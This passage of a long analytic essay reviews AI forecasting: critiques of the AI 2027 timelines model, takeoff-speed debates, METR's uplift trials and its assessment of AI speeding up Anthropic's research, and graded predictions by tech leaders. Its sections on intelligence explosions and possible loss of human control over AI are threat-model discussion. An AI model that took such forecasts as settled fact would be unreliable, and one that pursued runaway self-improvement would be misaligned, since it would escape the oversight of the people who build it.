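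titotal objected most strongly to the second curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. The time for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As *n* grows, this approaches but never exceeds 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the horizon would grow from 15 minutes to 256 hours over the same period. The 45 months don't depend on the initial horizon. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026.

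Lifland and his colleagues defended the superexponential curve in December 2025, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They argued that an AI better than people at everything could do any task people can, however long it takes them, so its horizon would be infinite, and only a superexponential curve reaches infinity in a finite time. They also argued that long tasks mostly draw on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so extending the horizon from one year to two should be easier than extending it from one minute to two. They said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon to nanoseconds should also lengthen the first doubling time, because an AI that weak would be on an earlier and slower part of the curve.

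This deals with the nanosecond test but not the broader worry. titotal fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points, and they matched the data about equally well. By 2030, the time horizon was infinite on one curve and only a few months on the other. The forecasters agreed that the data can't choose between such curves, so their case for a sharp acceleration rested on the argument about skills, which may be right but had not yet been tested against measurements.

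Another objection exposed a mistake. The model assumed that AI was making research 1.1 times as fast in 2025. When titotal ran it backwards to 2022, the factor fell to about 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. The cause was a bug that made the code give a speedup of 3.06 times, instead of 1.87, at the halfway point to a superhuman coder. Fixing it made the median date about nine months later.

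The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. With Lifland's inputs, the corrections together moved the time-horizon version's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The response calls this "normal" for a young field. The change is large for a forecast that hundreds of thousands of people had read, though 30% is still far from negligible.

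*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objects to the word "bad" in the title of titotal's critique and argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. Lifland had never relied on the model alone. In April 2025, his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's, because he suspected that the model had flaws he hadn't found.

### How the authors' dates moved

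AI 2027 has revised its forecasts several times and has changed the milestone it reports most prominently, from the superhuman coder in April 2025 to the automated coder, which is somewhat easier to reach. The automated coder arrives when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work, comes later than either.

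| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The dates in the headlines went from 2027 to "around 2030" to mid-2028, but the first was a most likely year for AGI, the second a median for AGI, and the third a median for automated coding. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped to the end of 2030 by January 2026, then moved about a year and a half earlier by April.

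Over a longer period, both men's forecasts have moved much earlier. AI Futures Project traces Kokotajlo's median for AGI from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020, though the early figures are reconstructed from his other statements. Lifland's forecast was 2060 in 2021. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022, after badly underestimating the scores on MATH and MMLU, and to 2038 by January 2024.

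AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April 2026 change. New METR results led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. This second change was a judgement about how good the model seemed, and at a doubling every four months it alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

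By August they had added two ways to estimate the date, one from revenue and one from uplift. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simplest uplift method assumes that the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.2, the date would be a year later.

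All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This agreement is weak evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own inputs for the full version.

The authors disagree much more than their medians suggest. In Lifland and colleagues' August charts, Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that an automated coder will arrive by April 2030. Lifland doesn't reach 90% until October 2070. The third author, Brendan Halstead, has a median of January 2029.

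Many others in the field changed their minds in the same order. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that its host, Rob Wiblin, recorded a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened during 2025, and that opinion had begun to reverse by the time he published it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. These people were probably reacting to the same few model releases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

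Since August 2026, the AI 2027 authors have made their forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, they had not settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing development, and some had assumed they did not. The condition makes the forecasts clearer but harder to score. If governments or companies deliberately hold AI back and no automated coder appears by 2030, the authors can say the condition was not met, and nobody will be able to show that they were wrong.

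## Forecasts of takeoff speed and of AI speeding up its own research

In *AI 2027*, the takeoff happens because AI speeds up AI research. Philosophers and economists debated that idea long before AI could help with research, but for years they made almost no forecasts that could be scored. Since 2025, researchers have been measuring how much AI speeds up the people who build it, so some of the newer forecasts can now be checked.

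### The fast view and the gradual view

Besides the fast takeoff of minutes to days, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a moderate one of months or years and a slow one of decades or centuries, according to AI Impacts. Bostrom expected a takeoff to be explosive if it happened at all, and expressed the reason as a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

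Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make further gains. As long as people do the work, the effort grows slowly. Once the AI does most of it, every gain adds to the effort behind the next one, and progress accelerates unless further gains get harder just as quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky held a stronger version of this view, that a single project's AI might go from below human ability to far above it in weeks or even hours, too quickly for anyone else to catch up.

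In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that useful abilities come from many small innovations that spread between firms, so no single project would get far ahead. He still expected fast growth. In a simple model he published in 2001, the economy grows by 4.3% a year before machines can replace workers and by about 40% a year afterwards. At the faster rate, it would double about every two years instead of every sixteen.

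Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in 2018. He argued that people will build and use AI that is fairly good at improving AI before anyone builds AI that is brilliant at it. He therefore predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate.

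The test depends heavily on how quickly AI's share of the economy grows. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years while contributing almost nothing to output, then dominate the economy soon after it becomes noticeable. A reader replied in the comments with an example in which human output stays at 100, AI output triples every year, and the two add up. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years the total rose from about 101 to 200, just short of a doubling. Ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so the takeoff counts as slow.

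If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grows by the same factor every year and never jumps. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 12.5 to 125, and in the four years before that the total rises only from 100 to 112.5.

Some critics think output is the wrong thing to measure. People could lose control of AI before growth speeds up, and new technologies sometimes lower measured productivity at first, while firms reorganise. The prediction also combines several claims, so someone who expects AI to kill everyone before the economy ever doubles in a year will reject it, whatever they think about the speed of technical progress.

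Neither kind of doubling has happened, so nobody can score Christiano's prediction. His premise has held up, since companies are using AI that is good but not brilliant at research while people still direct most of the work. Hanson's picture has also matched events well so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the leading company is barely ahead of its nearest American rival. But Bostrom's fast phase starts only when AI does most of the work of improving AI, so a gradual approach to that point doesn't refute him.

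People who expect a gradual takeoff may still expect it soon. In November 2026 Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. If that happened and world output then doubled within a year, the fast view would be right by Christiano's own test.

### The Olympiad forecasts

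In late 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question they disagreed on that would resolve within a few years. This was hard because they had fairly similar expectations for the years before a takeoff. One candidate was whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance. In February 2022, after looking through old Olympiad problems and medal thresholds, Christiano recorded 8% for a gold medal and 4% for solving the contest's hardest problem.

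AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. That gives Yudkowsky's forecast a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's 0.85, both poor. The domain experts in the 2022 tournament did about as badly as Christiano, and the superforecasters did worse.

The ratio between the two forecasts is more informative than either score. Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, and this likelihood ratio of two means that an onlooker should double their odds on Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which is the same factor of two. He also said that it might raise his own probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to about 50%, slightly more than the 46% that a factor of two implies.

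Yudkowsky's higher number came mostly from his general view that progress is hard to predict and can jump. The mathematics contest is evidence about that view, but not about whether AI that can do research will rapidly improve itself. The 2025 systems solved five of the six problems but missed the hardest. Christiano had thought AI was less likely to solve the hardest problem, and he was right about that outcome. AI solved the hardest problem a year later.

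The broader history of AI in mathematics also fits both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve high-school contest problems in 2024, won gold in 2025 and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Each year AI advanced one large step from its previous level, roughly as Christiano expected. But the steps were so large that almost every forecaster failed to predict them, as Yudkowsky would have expected.

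### How much AI tools speed people up

Forecasts of uplift test the mechanism behind a fast takeoff more directly. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, most of which would take an hour or two. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and models from Anthropic.

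METR also collected forecasts of the result.

| Who estimated | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | 39% less |
| AI experts, beforehand | 38% less |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

All three groups wrongly expected a speedup. The estimate of the slowdown is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. It applies to people who knew their code very well and were using early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence about beginners or later models. The programmers' mistake is probably the more lasting finding, because even after doing the work they believed that AI had saved them time.

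METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and this time found uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, Lifland and colleagues report, meaning that programmers with AI finished tasks 4% to 20% faster. METR thought this was too low. According to a passage reprinted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, more and more programmers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those were probably the people it helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time tasks when a programmer was running several AI agents at once. The best method for measuring uplift had become less usable as the tools improved, and METR decided to change the design.

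The alternatives, such as asking people, involve more guesswork. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the average answer was that AI made coding four times as fast. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, judged that a similar survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions badly.

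Another method starts from the amount of code. In July, METR (2026) considered what it would mean for an Anthropic researcher to produce eight times as much code. Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code is not eight times the research. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, a standard economic formula called Cobb–Douglas gives

uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

METR tried other standard formulas, and all of them gave an uplift above 2. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. AI often writes longer code than a person would, which would make the true uplift lower. On the other hand, METR assumed that AI did not speed up the rest of the job, and the true uplift would be higher if it did.

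These figures describe how fast people work. Forecasters expected AI progress itself to speed up much less. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had predicted that AI would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *METR time horizons now 10x/year* gives about early 2028 as a guess for when companies would double the pace of their research.

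Forecasts of full automation varied more. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% or higher chance that AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gave just under 30% for full automation of AI research by the same date, up from about 15%.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

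Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine scores for unreleased models, internal training data and the work of Anthropic's researchers. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times as fast.

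The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the scores of Anthropic's best models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

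METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had mattered a lot in late 2025. It was confident that the acceleration was not simply the result of Anthropic increasing its training compute faster. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR gave the polls very little weight.

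Outsiders can't check most of this because, METR writes, Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, and METR was allowed to describe where the redactions affected its conclusions. Readers who find the public evidence thin still have to decide how far to trust METR, which has a good record of publishing awkward results, including those of its own trial.

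Anthropic had also been approaching the same number. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. Its private version put the central estimate just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were also getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure.

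In September, OpenAI published figures on its own researchers' use of AI. According to Patel, the 10% who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

These figures measure how much AI the researchers used, not how much faster OpenAI's models improved. A company could automate most of its coding without its models improving much faster, if its researchers spent the time saved waiting for training runs.

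### Other explanations for the doubling

Several readers accepted METR's data but doubted its explanation. In November, nostalgebraist, who had criticised Cotra's biological anchors model, suggested another in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, after showing no such change in 2024. OpenAI's had roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI agents for that because they weren't good enough yet. Since each company had sped up once, by about the same factor, nostalgebraist asked why Anthropic's doubling shouldn't be the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

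This is a serious objection, since the cause of the acceleration determines what happens next. A better training method speeds up progress once, and progress then continues at the new rate. If AI is doing the research, progress should keep getting faster as the AI improves. METR's estimate that AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration is meant to settle the question, but the main reasons for the estimate are redacted.

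Another reader, dprkay (2026), redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the points also fit a single jump when Anthropic trained its larger Mythos models, followed by progress about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast as before. In this reading, progress did accelerate, but by less than a factor of two for most of 2026, reaching that factor only recently. The comment also lists more ordinary explanations, including growth in research staff and noise. Mowshowitz, who largely accepts METR's conclusion, agrees that the public models alone could suggest a one-time step. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

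EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause of the acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, METR's central estimate, it is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would greatly surprise forecasters. If the true pace is only 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the same share gives 1.24, which is within the range that Greenblatt had predicted and would not surprise forecasters.

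### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. In August the group had estimated that events were running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Even in Kokotajlo's August model, the group's most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

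They responded by moving their dates much earlier. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and his co-authors had expected it later. They define this as AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Now they all think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

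They used several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | Some time in 2027 |
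| Keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run. The first method has two dates because allowing for uncertainty in the inputs changes the answer, and the fourth has two because its result depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago. Davidson's model assumes that better software alone can keep progress accelerating, which is one of the main points in dispute. The last method gave later dates under the added condition that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May.

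As in August, the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic's staff, and an error in either would move several dates at once. The automation figures, for instance, are ratings by Anthropic's own models, according to which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The authors say they published quickly because the subject was urgent and that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the broad conclusion.

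The last method relies too heavily on a few unusual runs. Kokotajlo's August model gave a speed-up this large a probability of under 4%, so filtering its runs keeps only that small group. This would be right if METR had measured 1.7 exactly, but its estimate is so uncertain that the slower runs should keep some weight. Suppose 4% of runs have a speed-up near 1.7 and the rest are near 1.2. If METR's findings are five times as likely in the faster group, that group's probability rises from 4% to only 17%. The findings would have to be 24 times as likely to make the two groups equally probable.

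This doesn't show that the authors moved too far. A surprise at the 4% level is also a reason to think the August model was badly built, and they spend part of the update looking for what went wrong. But the February 2027 date comes from the same model, so someone who distrusts the model has little reason to trust that date.

### From one company's speed-up to a takeoff

The amount of progress still needed matters more than the pace of progress, though most of the debate has been about pace. Suppose that a superhuman AI researcher was two years away at the old pace. At double that pace it would take a year, arriving in November 2027. It would take 18 months at 1.3 times the old pace and eight months at three times, so the arrival date varies by less than a year across METR's range. But if it was six years away at the old pace, doubling the pace would only bring it forward to late 2029.

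METR's assessment contains little about that distance because it measured progress on well-specified tasks, and the hardest part of replacing a top researcher may be deciding what to work on. A speed-up of 1.7 could come from AI that codes superbly but has mediocre judgement, or from AI that codes a little worse but chooses experiments well. In the typical filtered run of the AI Futures Project's model, AI matched a median human researcher at choosing experiments in September 2026. That is a strong claim about systems that people still supervise closely, and it partly explains why the method's date is so early.

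Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel thinks this matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies mostly want any change that improves a model, even if nobody knows why it works. Persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas may therefore be enough for AI research. His argument is reasonable, but the AI would still need computing power to test its ideas.

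Another argument from METR's figure to a takeoff rests on how much extra labour the figure implies. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires far more than doubling researchers' speed. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms, and researchers speed up only the algorithms. If each normally contributes half of progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, or 2.5 times as fast if they contribute two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about AI's role. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if that matters as much as their labour, the required uplift is the square of the improvement in algorithms, or between four and nine. Finally, faster progress uses up the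 easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour, which brings her estimate to about ten.

This is close to the factor of 12 in the staff polls, but the match is weak evidence, because the polls were casual and METR's trial showed how far off such impressions can be. Cotra says a figure substantially above or below ten is also plausible. But if she is roughly right, AI has already changed the work of Anthropic's researchers enormously, and a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

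Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, had argued the opposite in September. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he calculated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, because each further gain takes more resources than the last. In the simplest version of such a loop, each unit of progress produces a fraction *r* of another unit, and overall progress is 1/(1 − *r*) times as fast as it would be without the loop. The loop sustains itself only when *r* reaches 1.

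Naam's estimate implies that *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2 and that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.11 to 1.25. METR's estimate of 1.7 would mean that *r* is about 0.41, which on this rough arithmetic makes the loop two to four times as strong as Naam thought. The loop would still have to become about 2.4 times as strong to run away, which might happen because *r* should rise as AI takes over more of the work. Naam wrote before METR's assessment and acknowledged that he might be wrong, as earlier forecasters of AI had been.

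Even if AI fully replaced human researchers, a fixed stock of computing power would limit how many experiments it could run, and training each new generation could take months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* concludes that these physical limits would slow progress but might not prevent a takeoff, since better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs.

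Well-informed people still disagree about the date, although less than they used to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new forecasts moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He also thinks anyone shocked by METR's findings should have taken the companies' own statements more seriously months earlier.

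According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, one of the best-known sceptics of short timelines, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Their probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.5, so even an explosion in 2028 would be only modest evidence for Kokotajlo's view over Erdil's.

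The next year of scores should give more evidence about what caused Anthropic's doubling. If it came from a new training method, Anthropic's models should keep improving at roughly the present rate through 2027. If AI is now doing enough of the research to speed itself up, their improvement on the capabilities index should accelerate again, and other companies that automate their research to the same degree should see the same acceleration.

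## Public predictions and bets by company leaders, researchers and sceptics

Few people read METR's assessments or forecasting tournament reports. Most AI forecasts that reach the public come from company leaders and famous researchers, who name a date in an interview or a post and seldom give a probability. Without a probability, nobody can calculate a Brier score, but anyone can check whether the event happened and how late it was.

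### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

AI Forecast Ledger's site *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. In one projection, the supply grows another 25.7% by 2055 and the shortage persists.

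These figures show that the advice about training was bad, because a student who followed it in 2016 stayed out of a profession that still needed people ten years later. The figures are weaker evidence about Hinton's literal prediction that AI would do better than radiologists. Hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if AI read scans better, because radiologists also carry out procedures and advise other doctors.

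### Driverless cars

In October 2015 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, said the company would have a fully autonomous car in about three years. A year later he promised that a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure".

None of this happened on time. Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat of each car. It started running some cars without one in January 2026, more than seven years after the 2018 deadline, and these cars still work only within set areas of a few cities. On 4 December 2026 Tesla had 1,958 driverless vehicles registered in Texas, its main market, about 0.2% of the million that Musk had promised for 2020.

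Other executives did no better. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reprints a list of 20 predictions about driverless cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true, though some were seven years overdue.

Driverless taxis eventually arrived, mostly from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. By September 2026 they were open to the public in 14 American cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That month Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, about 51,000 a day. But its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The technology works well enough to sell, but the finances are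 less encouraging. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that loss came from the division's other businesses.

### Smarter than any human, and agents at work

In March 2024 Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year". There was no agreed definition of "smarter", but the prediction failed under any definition that covers most of what people do. In November 2026 even the AI Futures Project, whose timelines are among the shortest, still expected such AI to arrive later, so Musk's prediction is at least eleven months late.

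Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger grades this as a miss too, although Altman wrote only that it "may" happen, so the forecast could not strictly be wrong. The grade seems right for the American economy as a whole, where generative AI of every kind assisted with only about 5.7% of working hours at the end of 2025. It is less clearly right for software, because coding agents were by then doing a large share of the programming at some AI companies.

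### Ninety per cent of code

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months", and said it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Fortune (2025) took him to mean 90% of all the code produced, which is the natural reading.

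In September 2025 a columnist at The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the prediction, and it gave an F. Claude had no way to survey the world's code. Amodei defended only a narrower claim, telling an interviewer that autumn that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, he said it was true of many teams.

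Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the narrower claim about seven months after the prediction. It estimated, from public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff, that AI was writing about half of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. Only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting throwaway scripts would have brought the share closer to 90%, but few people would count code that way. Its guess was that Anthropic would reach 90% nine to fifteen months after the prediction.

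Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at more than 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's amended filing for its share sale gives a figure of over 90% for September 2026, according to a Chinese news brief, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Anthropic therefore probably passed 90% 14 to 18 months after Amodei spoke, or 8 to 12 months after the later of his two deadlines.

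That settles the claim only for Anthropic. Its engineers build the coding tool, can use new models before customers do, and have strong reasons to use them for everything, so their habits are a poor guide to how banks, hospitals or government departments write software. Even at Anthropic, writing 90% of the code is much less than doing 90% of the work. Redwood Research guessed that having AI write that much of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to write code of little value.

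Amodei made a bigger prediction in the same conversation. He was 70% or 80% confident that in two to four years, between March 2027 and March 2029, AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote job. Because he gave a probability, people will be able to score the prediction if they can agree on what would fulfil it.

### Does "six months" mean six to eighteen?

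Todd looked back over the 18 months to October 2026 and concluded that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Todd judged that someone who took their forecasts of six months to mean six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

The table applies the same multiple to the predictions above.

| Prediction | Stated wait | Three times that wait ends in | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
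| Hinton: AI better than radiologists | 5 years from 2016 | 2031 | Still more radiologists than in 2016 |
| Musk: fully autonomous Tesla | 3 years from October 2015 | October 2024 | Limited areas only, since January 2026 |
| Musk: a million robotaxis | 20 months from April 2019 | April 2024 | About 2,000 registered in Texas |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | 21 months from March 2024 | Mid-2029 | Not met |
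| Altman: agents join the workforce | 12 months from January 2025 | January 2028 | Arguably met in software |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | 6 months from March 2025 | September 2026 | Met at Anthropic by September 2026 |

Amodei's prediction only just passes, and only for his own company. It fails if one uses his lower figure of three months. Both of Musk's predictions about cars fail badly, as do the executives' predictions that were due in 2018 or 2019. Tripling the wait is so generous that Hinton's and Altman's predictions, and Musk's claim about AI smarter than any human, can't fail yet.

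Todd meant the rule for recent statements about AI by people who run AI companies, so testing it on cars is a little unfair. An AI company can adopt a coding tool as soon as the tool works, whereas a driverless car has to cope with rare events on public roads, satisfy regulators and find paying passengers. The rule probably holds best for things that AI companies build and use themselves. Automating AI research is one of those things, so leaders' predictions about it may be less wrong than Musk's were about cars. But of the cases here, only Amodei's is a real test that the rule passes. Applied to his prediction about Nobel-level AI, the rule gives a date anywhere from 2027 to 2037.

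### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of predictions with dates attached about cars, robots, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018. Many people thought him very pessimistic at the time. He has graded the predictions every year since and intends to continue until 2050. In January 2026 he judged that they had held up well and that, if anything, he had been slightly too optimistic.

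He has good grounds for saying so. He predicted that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, and they made up less than 8.5% in 2025. He also predicted that no robot would carry a parcel from a van into a house before 2025, even in a laboratory, and he has still seen no plausible demonstration. Folding laundry, another physical task, is among the overdue milestones in the 2016 survey of researchers.

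However, most of his predictions say that an event will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction is correct whether the event happens that year, thirty years later or never. Anyone who expects technology to develop slowly will get many of these predictions right, so these successes do little to show whether his dates were close.

Brooks also judges some of his own predictions generously. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He acknowledged that by January 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like one, but he didn't count it because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck, and because the cars stop in fewer places than human drivers would. He has a point about the staff. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests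 for confirmation at dark traffic lights that the replies fell behind and stationary cars blocked junctions. But most passengers would call a car with nobody at the wheel driverless, and by that definition Brooks was off by about eight years.

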